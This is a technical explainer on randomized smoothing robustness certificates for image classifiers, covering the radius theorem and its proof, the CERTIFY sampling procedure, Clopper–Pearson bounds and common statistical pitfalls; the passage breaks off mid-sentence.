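# The two layers of probability in randomized smoothing robustness certificates

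## What is randomized smoothing?

Randomized smoothing is a machine learning technique for making classifiers resistant to small, deliberate changes in their input. It builds a second classifier from an existing one, such as a neural network that labels photographs. The second classifier adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. For a particular photograph, one can then prove that no change below a certain size will alter the second classifier's answer. Researchers call this guarantee a robustness certificate. In practice, the proof relies on an estimate from a finite random sample, so the procedure has a small chance, usually at most 0.1 percent, of issuing a false certificate.

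### Small changes that fool a classifier

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. In the early 2010s, two groups found that classifiers with excellent test scores were surprisingly easy to mislead. As Brau, Piras and colleagues recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial co-written by one of the discoverers, Battista Biggio's group showed that an attacker could evade a trained classifier by treating the search for a harmful change as a minimization problem. Christian Szegedy's group independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input chosen to make the classifier err, and it is often too small for a person to see.

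It matters that the perturbation is picked, because random noise of the same size would almost never cause the error. Brau and colleagues point out that adversarial perturbations are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. A good score on ordinary test photographs, even grainy ones, is therefore little evidence that a classifier resists them.

Proving anything about "small" changes to an image requires a way to measure them. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels can be written as a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. By convention, these numbers run from 0 to 1 instead of the 0 to 255 used in image files. The Euclidean distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers, and the Euclidean norm (or ℓ2 norm) of a perturbation is the distance it moves the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in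 *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, on the 0 to 255 scale, a norm of 1.0 is enough to move a single pixel across the full range, a hundred pixels by about 25 each, or a thousand by about 8 each. A perturbation of the same norm spread evenly over all 150,528 numbers would change each by less than 1 on that scale.

Euclidean distance is convenient, but it doesn't closely match how people see images. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a Euclidean distance much greater than 1.0, though nobody would notice the difference. A guarantee in Euclidean distance covers only changes that are small by this measure.

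### Surviving known attacks versus having a certificate

The obvious response to adversarial perturbations is adversarial training, in which the developer searches for harmful perturbations during training and teaches the network to classify the perturbed images correctly. Ideally, training would minimize the worst error anywhere within a small ball around each training image. Nobody can find that worst point exactly for a large network, so training uses the worst point the search finds, and other points in the ball may produce larger errors.

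Testing the result has the same problem. Cohen and colleagues point out that if an attack finds no harmful perturbation, this shows only that this specific attack found none. A better attack may find one. Researchers have repeatedly proposed defenses and shown that they beat the known attacks, only for others to break them with stronger ones.

A certificate at radius R for a given input guarantees that every input within distance R gets the same label, whether the perturbation comes from a known attack, a future attack or an accidental cause such as dust on a camera lens.

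A certificate does not guarantee that the label is right. If a classifier confidently takes a heron for an umbrella, a certificate can only show that it will make the same mistake on every nearby image. Papers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the classifier is both correct and robust at a stated radius. Robustness also differs from certifiability, as Brau and colleagues stress. A network may be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify, because the distance from an input to its decision boundary has a simple formula, but it may not be robust, because that distance may be tiny.

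Robustness is hard to prove for neural networks. Deciding exactly whether a standard network is robust at a given input and radius is NP-complete, so in practice the known exact methods become too slow to use as networks grow. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had scaled past networks of about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes). Faster, inexact methods sometimes fail to certify an input that is robust, and at that time none could handle the networks used for ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories.

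### The construction

Randomized smoothing gets around this obstacle by leaving the network's own decision boundary alone and certifying a different function. Call the ordinary trained model the base classifier, f. Gaussian noise of level σ means that every number in the image gets its own independent random addition, drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class that f is most likely to give when such noise is added to the input:

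g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here x is the input, ε is the noise, and N(0, σ²I) means independent normal noise with standard deviation σ on every coordinate.

Suppose we make a thousand copies of a photograph of a heron, add fresh noise to each, run f on all of them, and count each answer as one vote. If 810 copies come back as "heron" and 120 as "crane," with the rest scattered over other birds, then g's answer is very probably "heron." We can't be certain because g is defined by the exact probabilities of f's answers under noise. Finding those would take infinitely many copies, and a thousand votes only estimate them. g's answer doesn't depend on f's answer for the clean photograph, and the two can differ.

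g is stable because if an attacker shifts the photograph slightly, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts by the same amount, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily. A label that won by a wide margin over the old cloud can lose over the new one only if the shift is large enough. The radius theorem gives the required size, which depends only on σ and on how strongly the winning class leads. Cohen and colleagues offer the intuition that the big random perturbations "drown out" the small adversarial one. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a 224-by-224 color image has a typical norm of about 194, while the certified perturbations have norms around 1.

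More noise makes larger radii possible, but it also makes images harder to classify. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the best noise level for a radius of 0.5 was σ = 0.25, and that smoothed classifier labeled 67 percent of unperturbed images correctly. For a radius of 3.0, the best level was σ = 1.00, and accuracy on unperturbed images fell to 44 percent.

The base classifier therefore has to cope with noisy images, and a network trained only on clean ones generally does not. The guarantee is valid for any f, but it is of little use when f is poor, so researchers usually add noise to the training images too. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this training in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. With σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, standard smoothing reached a certified accuracy of 45.4 percent at radius 0.5 when the base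 classifier had trained on noisy images, and 0.2 percent when it had not.

### Where the method came from, and how far it has got

Several researchers had tried classifying noisy copies as a heuristic defense before anyone proved a guarantee for it. Lecuyer and colleagues gave the first proof, for a method they called PixelDP. "DP" stands for differential privacy, a theory about releasing statistics from a database without exposing the people in it. An algorithm is differentially private if its random output has nearly the same distribution on any two databases that differ slightly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, explains that PixelDP treats the image as the database and two images close together in pixel distance as neighboring databases. Lecuyer and colleagues used this approach to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet.

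Li and colleagues then proved a stronger guarantee using information theory. Both guarantees were loose, meaning the smoothed classifier was always more robust than they showed. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues proved a tight bound for Gaussian noise. If you know only how often f returns each class under the noise, you can't prove a larger radius. Their proof didn't use differential privacy, so they dropped the old name and called the technique randomized smoothing.

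Randomized smoothing drew attention because it requires so little of the network. The theorem holds for any function f, so the same proof covers larger or unusual architectures, with no need to examine their internals. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) note in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that the method works even on a model that can only be queried through an API. In 2019, this generality let Cohen and colleagues certify 49 percent accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, when no other kind of certified defense had worked on full-resolution ImageNet.

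Randomized smoothing is no longer the only way to certify robustness on ImageNet. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change, which yields certificates without randomness. They reached 22.4 percent certified accuracy at radius 1.0 and 41.2 percent at radius 36/255, or about 0.14. Smoothing is still well ahead at the larger radii. Much of its recent progress builds on *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, in which Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put a pretrained diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, in front of the classifier to remove the noise. This raised smoothing's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71 percent.

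In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) also trained the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes, and report certified accuracy of 74 percent at radius 0.5 and 64 percent at radius 1.0. They certified only 100 ImageNet images, so the first number could easily be off by four or five points. It is also higher than the 64.4 percent that Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured at radius 0.5 in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, using a similar off-the-shelf combination of denoiser and classifier. The method's certified accuracy at that radius seems to be somewhere between two thirds and three quarters.

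### The probability it relies on

The standard normal distribution is the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its distribution function, Φ, gives the probability that a draw is at or below a given value. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84, and Φ(2) ≈ 0.977. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to a value, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33, and Φ⁻¹(0.999) ≈ 3.09. The value grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. Smoothing uses Φ⁻¹ to convert a class's share of the votes into a distance in units of σ, which is possible because Gaussian noise along any single direction follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

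Nobody can compute that share exactly when f is a neural network, because it would mean averaging f over every possible noise pattern in 150,528 dimensions. Researchers have to estimate it by running f on a finite number of noisy copies of the image. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph. *RRISE* (2026), a paper on reducing the computation certification requires, estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images this way takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

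The votes for one class follow a binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with the same probability p. The chance of exactly k successes is

P(k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The average count is np and the standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)). If f returns "heron" with true probability 0.8, then 100 copies will typically give 80 heron votes, give or take 4. With 100,000 copies the observed share will typically fall within about 0.13 percentage points of the truth. More copies narrow the uncertainty, but no finite number removes it.

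A rule that turns a vote count into a range of plausible values for p has confidence level 1 − α if, whatever the true p is, the range contains p with probability at least 1 − α. The customary α in this field is 0.001, for a confidence level of 99.9 percent. If the rule were run 10,000 times on fresh samples, we would expect it to miss p about ten times at most. The probability describes how the rule performs over random samples, since p itself is a fixed number. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, states explicitly that the guarantee is of this frequentist kind and offers no assurance about any individual estimate after the fact.

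Probability thus enters randomized smoothing in two places. The first, the smoothing layer, is the Gaussian noise in the definition of g. The second, the sampling layer, is the randomness of the finite set of noisy copies used to estimate g.

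## What does the Gaussian noise decide?

Suppose we could compute every probability exactly, without sampling. The Gaussian noise would still matter, because it determines which function g is. But g's answers would not be random, and the certified radius would follow from an ordinary theorem.

### A fixed function defined by noise

The smoothed classifier g is defined using random noise, but its output is not random. For each input x and class c, the probability that f returns c on x + ε is an average over every possible noise pattern. This probability is a fixed number, just as the average roll of a fair die is 3.5 regardless of how any particular roll lands. g(x) is the class with the largest probability, so the same photograph always gets the same answer.

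*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) identifies this averaging as the Weierstrass transform, a classical operation that turns even a jagged function into a smooth one. The base classifier may switch from "heron" to "crane" when one pixel changes slightly, but the probability that it outputs "heron" under noise can only change gradually as the input moves.

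Cohen and colleagues leave g undefined where two classes tie for first place. This does not affect the certificate, which covers only inputs at which one class is strictly ahead.

### The radius theorem

Let c_A be the class that f is most likely to return on noisy copies of x, let p_A be its probability, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns c_A at x + δ for every perturbation δ whose Euclidean norm is less than

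R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If there are only two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A. The bell curve is symmetric, so Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the formula becomes

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

This theorem guarantees that if p_A and p_B have the stated values, g gives the same label to every input within distance R, with no probability of failure. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe smoothing as converting a probabilistic separation between classes into a deterministic guarantee. The theorem still holds if we replace p_A with a smaller number and p_B with a larger one, although R shrinks. We can therefore use cautious estimates from a finite sample in place of the exact values.

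The two-class formula also gives a valid radius when there are many classes, because all the other classes together have probability 1 − p_A and the runner-up can't have more than that. Suppose the exact probabilities for the heron photograph were 0.81 for "heron" and 0.12 for "crane," with σ = 0.5. The full formula gives R ≈ 0.51 and the two-class formula gives 0.44. The two-class formula certifies no radius when p_A is below one half, even if the top class is well ahead of every other class. Cohen and colleagues use it anyway, because they observed that the votes the top class doesn't get tend to go to a single runner-up.

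The running example from here on is an input with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.326, the two-class formula gives R ≈ 1.163. With the same σ, R would be 0.641 for p_A = 0.9, 1.545 for p_A = 0.999, and 1.860 for p_A = 0.9999. The radius grows slowly but has no upper limit. It is infinite only if p_A is exactly 1, which would require f to return c_A essentially everywhere, because Gaussian noise can reach every point in the space.

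### The proof for two classes

Fix an input x and a perturbation δ. The noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud centered on x, and the noisy copies of x + δ form a cloud of the same shape centered on x + δ. We know only that f returns c_A on a share p_A of the first cloud, and we need to show that it returns c_A on more than half of the second.

We don't know where in the old cloud f returns c_A, so we have to allow for the worst case. Among all functions that return c_A on a share p_A of the old cloud, the worst case is the one that returns it on the smallest share of the new cloud.

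**Compare the two clouds.** At any point z, the density of the new cloud divided by the density of the old one is

μ_new(z) / μ_old(z) = exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ).

The dot product δ·(z − x) measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the shift, multiplied by the length of the shift. The ratio depends on z only through this product and increases with it. The shift makes points more probable if they lie more than halfway from x to x + δ, measured along its direction, and less probable if they lie short of halfway, including everything behind x. Moving z perpendicular to the shift doesn't change the ratio, which is why the number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula for R.

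**Build the worst f.** Imagine an opponent who has to assign c_A to a region containing a share p_A of the old cloud, and who wants that region to contain as little of the new cloud as possible. The opponent should start with the points where the ratio is lowest, those farthest behind x, and work forward until the quota is full. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) treats this as a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a limited space with whatever offers the best value per unit. The opponent ends up with a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary:

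H = {z : δ·(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p_A)}.

The boundary is perpendicular to δ and lies a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x in the direction of δ. Noise along any single direction is normal with standard deviation σ, so exactly a fraction p_A of the noise distribution centered at x lies behind the boundary.

**Check that no other f is worse.** Let t be the density ratio on the boundary. Inside H the ratio is at most t, and outside it is greater than t. Let h(z) be 1 where f returns c_A and 0 elsewhere. The share of the new cloud on which f returns c_A, minus the share inside H, is

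∫ outside H of h·μ_new − ∫ inside H of (1 − h)·μ_new.

The first term is what f gains by assigning c_A outside H, and the second is what it loses by assigning another class inside H. Replacing μ_new with t·μ_old can only lower this difference, because it lowers the first term and raises the second. The result is t times the same difference measured on the old cloud, which is zero because f returns c_A on a share p_A of the old cloud and H contains the same share. The original difference is therefore at least zero, so f returns c_A on at least as much of the new cloud as H contains. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 to find the best test for deciding which of two distributions a sample came from.

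**Measure the half-space after the shift.** The new center is closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖. The distance that remains is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖, or Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations. The share of the new cloud behind the boundary is therefore

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is greater than one half exactly when the expression inside Φ is positive, which means ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). That completes the proof.

With more than two classes, by the same argument, a rival class with initial probability p_B can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The top class remains the most likely as long as its lowest possible probability exceeds the rival's highest, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the full formula.

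### The worst-case curve

Besides the radius, the proof gives the lowest possible top-class probability at every distance from x. The values below are for the running example.

| Distance from x | Lowest possible probability of c_A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.966 |
| 0.5 | 0.908 |
| 0.75 | 0.796 |
| 1.0 | 0.628 |
| 1.1 | 0.550 |
| 1.163 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | 0.250 |

At distance 1.1, g's answer is still certain, but the top class may be ahead by only 55 to 45. The center of the cloud started 1.163 from the opponent's boundary and is now 0.063 from it, so the region beyond the boundary holds 45 percent of the cloud, up from 1 percent. A 55 to 45 lead is enough when the probabilities are known exactly, but it becomes a practical problem when a deployed system has to find the winner from a limited number of votes.

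These values are lower bounds, and the real probability may be much higher. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives both lower and upper bounds. The upper bound at distance 1.1 is Φ(2.326 + 2.2), or about 0.999997. If we know only that p_A = 0.99 at x, the probability at distance 1.1 could be anywhere between 0.55 and almost 1.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* reaches the same curve a second way. It proves that a class's smoothed probability, once converted with Φ⁻¹, can't change by more than 1/σ per unit of distance. In the running example, the converted value starts at 2.326 and can fall by at most 2 per unit, so it can't reach zero, where the probability is one half, before distance 1.163. The paper also derives a limit on how fast the unconverted probability can change, but that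 limit never certifies a distance of more than about 0.63σ, however close p_A is to 1.

### In what sense the bound is tight

Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about f. For any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier has the same p_A and p_B at x, but its smoothed version no longer returns c_A after the perturbation. In the two-class case, this classifier is the half-space from the proof. A method that used only p_A and p_B and certified a larger radius would be wrong about that classifier.

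The half-space changes with the direction of δ, so a single f need not be the worst case in every direction. For a two-class linear classifier, however, R is exactly the distance to the nearest change of label. Such a classifier returns one class where w·x + b is positive and the other where it is negative. Smoothing doesn't change its answers, because a Gaussian centered on one side of the boundary has more than half its mass on that side. Cohen and colleagues show that R equals |w·x + b|/‖w‖, the true distance to the boundary.

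If the decision boundary is flat, the certified radius R does not depend on the noise level σ. An input at distance 1.163 from the boundary has p_A = 0.99 at σ = 0.5 and p_A ≈ 0.878 at σ = 1, and both give R ≈ 1.163. More noise increases R only when p_A falls more slowly than it would for a flat boundary.

### A small radius does not prove fragility

For other classifiers, R can be far too small. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the input is a single number and σ = 1. The base classifier returns class −1 between about −0.668 and 0.668, and class 1 everywhere else. At x = 0, about 49.6 percent of the noise falls inside this interval and 50.4 percent outside, so g returns class 1 with p_A ≈ 0.504, and the theorem certifies a radius of 0.01.

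As x moves away from zero in either direction, the share of noise landing inside the interval falls, because an interval of fixed width catches the most noise when the bell curve is centered on it. The probability of class 1 therefore rises, to about 0.68 at x = 1 and 0.99 at x = 3. Since g returns class 1 everywhere, no perturbation can change its answer, and its true radius is infinite. Yet adjusting t can make the certified radius at zero arbitrarily small.

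A half-space classifier with p_A = 0.504 would have its boundary 0.01 away. The two classifiers have the same p_A, so a valid formula that uses only p_A must give both of them the smaller radius. A certificate of 0.01 therefore means that perturbations smaller than 0.01 are safe, but it is not evidence that an attack at 0.02 exists.

*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example for a variant that averages the network's confidence scores instead of counting votes. If every noisy copy gets a score of 0.55 for the top class, the average stays at 0.55 wherever the input moves, so the true radius is infinite. But a certificate based only on the average has to allow for a network that scores 1 on a half-space containing 55 percent of the noisy copies and 0 on the rest. At σ = 0.5, that gives a radius of about 0.06. The paper recovers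 much of the lost radius by also using the distribution of the scores.

Other researchers have used different kinds of extra information. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, add the gradient of the smoothed probability at x, which measures how fast it changes there, and certify a larger region for the same g. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) measures how much the usual certificate loses for two types of decision boundary, and finds that the loss grows with the boundary's curvature and the number of dimensions. The paper proves that measuring f under several noise distributions can bring the certificate arbitrarily close to perfect, but its proof needs a number of distributions that grows exponentially with the dimension. This is a serious obstacle for images, unless one already knows something about the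 shape of the boundary.

### What p_A is not

A p_A of 0.99 means that f returns the same class on 99 percent of the noisy copies of this one input, weighted by how likely the noise is. It does not mean "99 percent safe" or "99 percent sure."

p_A is the probability that the classifier returns its top label when Gaussian noise is added to the image, not the probability that this label is right. The formula for p_A doesn't include the true label, so a heron mistaken for an umbrella can also have a p_A of 0.99. Such mistakes are common. When Cohen and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.25, using 10,000 noisy copies of each image, the vote was decisive for 99 percent of the test images and decisive but wrong for 30 percent of them.

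p_A also differs from the network's own confidence. Kumar and colleagues point out that a vote cast with 51 percent confidence counts as much as one cast with 99 percent. A class could therefore win 95 percent of the votes and get a large radius even if the network was barely confident on any noisy copy.

When p_A is 0.99, the remaining 1 percent is the share of random noise patterns on which f returns some other class. It isn't an attack's chance of success. No perturbation inside R changes g's answer, so the success rate against g there is zero whether p_A is 0.99 or 0.7. Outside R, the theorem gives no probability, because an attacker chooses the perturbation and doesn't draw it at random. The theorem also doesn't cover attacks on f itself. For a 224-by-224 color image, the noise patterns are typically more than 160 times as large as the certified radius, so f's answers on them reveal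 little about whether a carefully chosen perturbation of norm 1 would fool it.

### When the base classifier is random

So far f has always returned the same class for the same noisy copy, but many modern systems can give different outputs for the same input. A network may keep dropout switched on, which disables a random selection of its units on each run. A language model usually draws each word at random from a list of likely ones. Cohen and colleagues state their theorem for "any deterministic or random function," and the proof needs only one small change to cover the random case. Let h(z) be the probability that f returns c_A on the noisy copy z. Every step still works when h(z) can take any value between 0 and 1 instead of only 0 or 1.

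p_A therefore averages over both the randomness inside f and the Gaussian noise. Suppose f always returns "heron" on half of the noisy copies and returns it with probability 0.98 on the other half. Then p_A = 0.99 and R ≈ 1.163 at σ = 0.5, the same as for a deterministic f that returns "heron" on 99 percent of the copies. In both cases g is a fixed function. An f that ignored the photograph and returned "heron" at random 99 percent of the time would get the same radius, although its g would return "heron" for every input.

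Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) use this freedom in *DensePure*. Carlini and colleagues had cleaned each noisy image with a single step of a diffusion model, which is fast enough to repeat thousands of times. Xiao and colleagues instead run the model's full random denoising process several times with different seeds, classify each result, and take a majority vote. The whole procedure, including this inner vote, serves as f. It takes much more computation, but they report certified accuracy on ImageNet that is on average 7 percent better than earlier methods achieved.

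In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to models that produce text from an image and a written prompt. They add noise only to the image and use a second model to judge whether each answer is harmful or harmless. Together the two models form a two-class classifier f, so R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) applies as before. The certificate covers only changes to the image, and it applies to the verdict, not to the wording of the answer, which may vary from run to run.

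If the guarantee is about the judge's verdict, the judge's mistakes are part of f. A guarantee that the answers are actually harmless needs an assumption about those mistakes. Seferis and colleagues assume that the judge is equally likely to mislabel a harmless answer and a harmful one, with a probability below one half, and they show that the observed majority is then smaller than the true one. If the judge's only mistake were to pass some harmful answers as harmless, the observed majority would be too large. For example, if 90 percent of the answers were harmless and the judge passed a fifth of the harmful ones, the measured share would be 92 percent.

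The theorem requires that how f treats a noisy copy, including any random choices it makes, depend only on that copy, and that every copy count toward p_A. Khilji and colleagues show what goes wrong when a system throws some copies away. Suppose it keeps one noisy copy in ten, and nine tenths of the copies it keeps are labeled "heron." The probability that a copy is both kept and labeled "heron" is 0.09, so the formula needs 0.09 rather than 0.9. The proof doesn't apply to 0.9 because that number is a ratio, and its denominator, the fraction of copies kept, can change as the input moves.

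In their simplest example, the input is a single number, σ = 1, and the system keeps only noisy copies below −1 or above 1. At x = −0.1, the winning class has 57.6 percent of the kept copies, which would give a radius of 0.191. But the label changes at zero, only 0.1 away. Khilji and colleagues found the same fault in a published classifier for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten categories. The classifier kept a noisy copy only when the network's confidence was above 0.9. They searched near each of 128 images and confirmed label changes inside the supposed radius for 12 of them.

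The fault can be fixed without changing the classifier's answers by counting discarded copies as a separate outcome and using the probability that a copy is both kept and given the label. For the published classifier, this reduced the certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from an apparent 60 percent to 32 percent. Ordinary smoothing, which discards no copies, reached 39 percent, so the filter's apparent advantage came entirely from the invalid calculation.

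## Where does the confidence level come from?

The radius theorem always holds, but it requires p_A, which nobody knows for a neural network. The standard procedure, CERTIFY, estimates p_A from a finite sample of noisy copies of the input. The confidence level describes how rarely that estimate leads to a false certificate.

### Why researchers estimate p_A

For a deep network, the region where f returns c_A has no usable formula, so the only practical way to check whether a point is in it is to run the network on that point. Checking a grid of points would take too many runs. Even with only two values per coordinate, a 224-by-224 color image would need 2^150,528 runs, a number with more than 45,000 digits.

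Random sampling works because the typical error in the observed share depends only on p_A and the number of copies, not on the number of pixels in the image. Cohen and colleagues could therefore use 100,000 copies for both ImageNet photographs and the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. Only the computing time differed, with a CIFAR-10 image taking 15 seconds.

### The steps of CERTIFY

CERTIFY takes the base classifier f, the noise level σ, the input x, two sample sizes n₀ and n, and the failure probability α. It then does the following.

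1. Draw n₀ noisy copies of x, run f on each, and take the most common answer as a guess at the top class. Call the guess ĉ. The usual n₀ is 100.
2. Draw n new noisy copies, run f on each, and count how many times it returns ĉ. Call the count k. The usual n is 100,000.
3. From k, n and α, compute p_low, a lower limit on the probability that f returns ĉ. The usual α is 0.001.
4. If p_low is above one half, return ĉ and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_low). Otherwise abstain, which means giving no answer.

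The pilot sample in step 1 can be small because it only has to identify the most probable class, and Cohen and colleagues observed that f usually assigns most noisy copies to one class. When the guess is wrong, the count in step 2 is almost always too low for a certificate, and the procedure abstains. If two classes have probabilities of 55 and 45 percent, a pilot sample of 100 copies favors the less probable class about 13 percent of the time. Abstaining in such cases loses little, because at σ = 0.5 even the exact radius would be only 0.06.

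### The Clopper–Pearson lower bound

Suppose "heron" gets 99,000 of the 100,000 votes in step 2. Its true probability may be somewhat below 0.99, with a lucky sample making up the difference. The Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934, asks how lucky the sample would have to be. It sets p_low to the value of p that solves

P(Bin(n, p) ≥ k) = α,

where Bin(n, p) stands for a binomial count. Any smaller p would make a count of k or more rarer than α, so the method rules it out. For 99,000 votes out of 100,000, p_low is about 0.9890. With σ = 0.5 this certifies a radius of 1.145, while the exact probability of 0.99 would give 1.163.

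Software computes p_low directly, without searching. Lin and colleagues write p_low as the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. The Python function that Cohen and colleagues used computes two-sided intervals, with half the error probability on each side, so they passed it 2α to get a one-sided limit at level α.

The limit p_low exceeds the true probability p with probability at most α. Since P(Bin(n, p) ≥ k) increases with p, p_low exceeds the true p exactly when the vote count k makes P(Bin(n, p) ≥ k) less than α. Let k* be the smallest such count. Then p_low is too high exactly when the vote count reaches k*, which has probability below α by the choice of k*. If no count up to n qualifies, p_low is never too high. In the running example k* is 99,097, so p_low is too high only when "heron" gets at least 97 more votes than the 99,000 we expect.

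This argument uses the exact binomial distribution and holds for every n and p. The Wald interval, the normal approximation taught in introductory statistics courses, has no such guarantee. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of control policies, rejects it because its true coverage falls far below the stated level when the probability is near 0 or 1. In smoothing, large radii come from probabilities near 1. If all ten of ten copies agree, the Wald interval has zero width, and the radius formula returns infinity.

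Some certificates still rest on approximations. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) uses the Wilson score interval, which is one of the more accurate ones. When nearly all votes agree, a one-sided Wilson lower limit is more cautious than Clopper–Pearson, but near one half it can be slightly too generous. With n = 1,000 and a true probability of exactly 0.5, the limit exceeds the true probability about 0.108 percent of the time, when α allows 0.1 percent. The excess is small, but a method meant to provide a proof can easily avoid it by using Clopper–Pearson.

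Other valid bounds certify smaller radii. Hoeffding's inequality subtracts the same margin from the observed share whether that share is 0.6 or 0.99. With 990 votes out of 1,000 at σ = 0.5, it certifies a radius of 0.74, while Clopper–Pearson certifies a radius of 0.99. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) also finds Clopper–Pearson significantly tighter than both Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities for probabilities near 0 and 1.

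### Proof of the guarantee

Cohen and colleagues proved that CERTIFY returns a false certificate with probability at most α.

Let p be the true probability that f returns ĉ, the pilot sample's guess. The n new copies are independent of the pilot sample, so k follows a binomial distribution with parameters n and p. By the Clopper–Pearson argument, p_low ≤ p with probability at least 1 − α. If p_low ≤ p and CERTIFY does not abstain, then p ≥ p_low > 1/2. No other class can have a probability that high, so g returns ĉ at x. The radius theorem remains true when a smaller number replaces p_A, so g also returns ĉ everywhere within σΦ⁻¹(p_low) of x. CERTIFY therefore returns a false certificate with probability at most α for each guess the pilot sample could have produced, and so the same bound holds for the whole procedure.

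The same α therefore bounds the probability that either the label is wrong or the radius is overstated. The guarantee doesn't depend on the pilot size n₀. A poor pilot sample makes CERTIFY abstain more often without making its certificates less reliable.

### Why the samples must be separate

The procedure uses the pilot votes only to choose a class, then discards them and counts that class's votes in a new sample. If it used one sample for both steps, the class would be chosen for its high vote count in that sample, so the count would no longer follow the binomial distribution that the proof needs.

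Suppose f returns "heron" and "crane" with probability one half each. Neither class is more likely, so any certificate for this input is false. A class chosen in advance needs about 50,490 of 100,000 votes for p_low to exceed one half, which happens with probability just under 0.001. If the procedure chooses the class after counting the votes, either class can reach that count, and the probability of a false certificate doubles to nearly 0.002.

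For certificates that require p_low above one half, picking and counting the class on the same draws can at most double the failure probability. It hardly matters on clear-cut inputs, because the same class wins every sample. That may be why the shortcut appears in published algorithms. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) gives a version of CERTIFY that uses it, so the procedure does not quite achieve its stated α.

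Khilji and colleagues state the general rule that, for their own certificates, one must either fix the event before seeing the samples used to count how often it occurs, or use limits that hold simultaneously for every event the data might select. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) needs many limits to hold at once, so it divides the failure probability equally among them. CERTIFY's pilot sample is simpler and adds only 100 runs to the existing 100,000.

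### What more copies buy

The table gives the certified radius for the running example when exactly 99 percent of the votes go to "heron," with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. The last column shows the largest radius CERTIFY could certify with the same number of copies.

| Copies counted (n) | Votes for "heron" | p_low | Certified radius | Radius if every vote agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 0.911 | 0.675 | 0.750 |
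| 1,000 | 990 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 1.232 |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 0.9865 | 1.106 | 1.599 |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 0.9890 | 1.145 | 1.906 |
| 1,000,000 | 990,000 | 0.9897 | 1.157 | 2.173 |

The exact radius is 1.163, so 1,000 copies already recover 85 percent of it, and the last 900,000 copies in the table add about 1 percent. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng found the same pattern on real networks. Using 10 to 100 times fewer copies commonly reduced the radius by about 20 percent, at the same confidence. They explain it with the approximation

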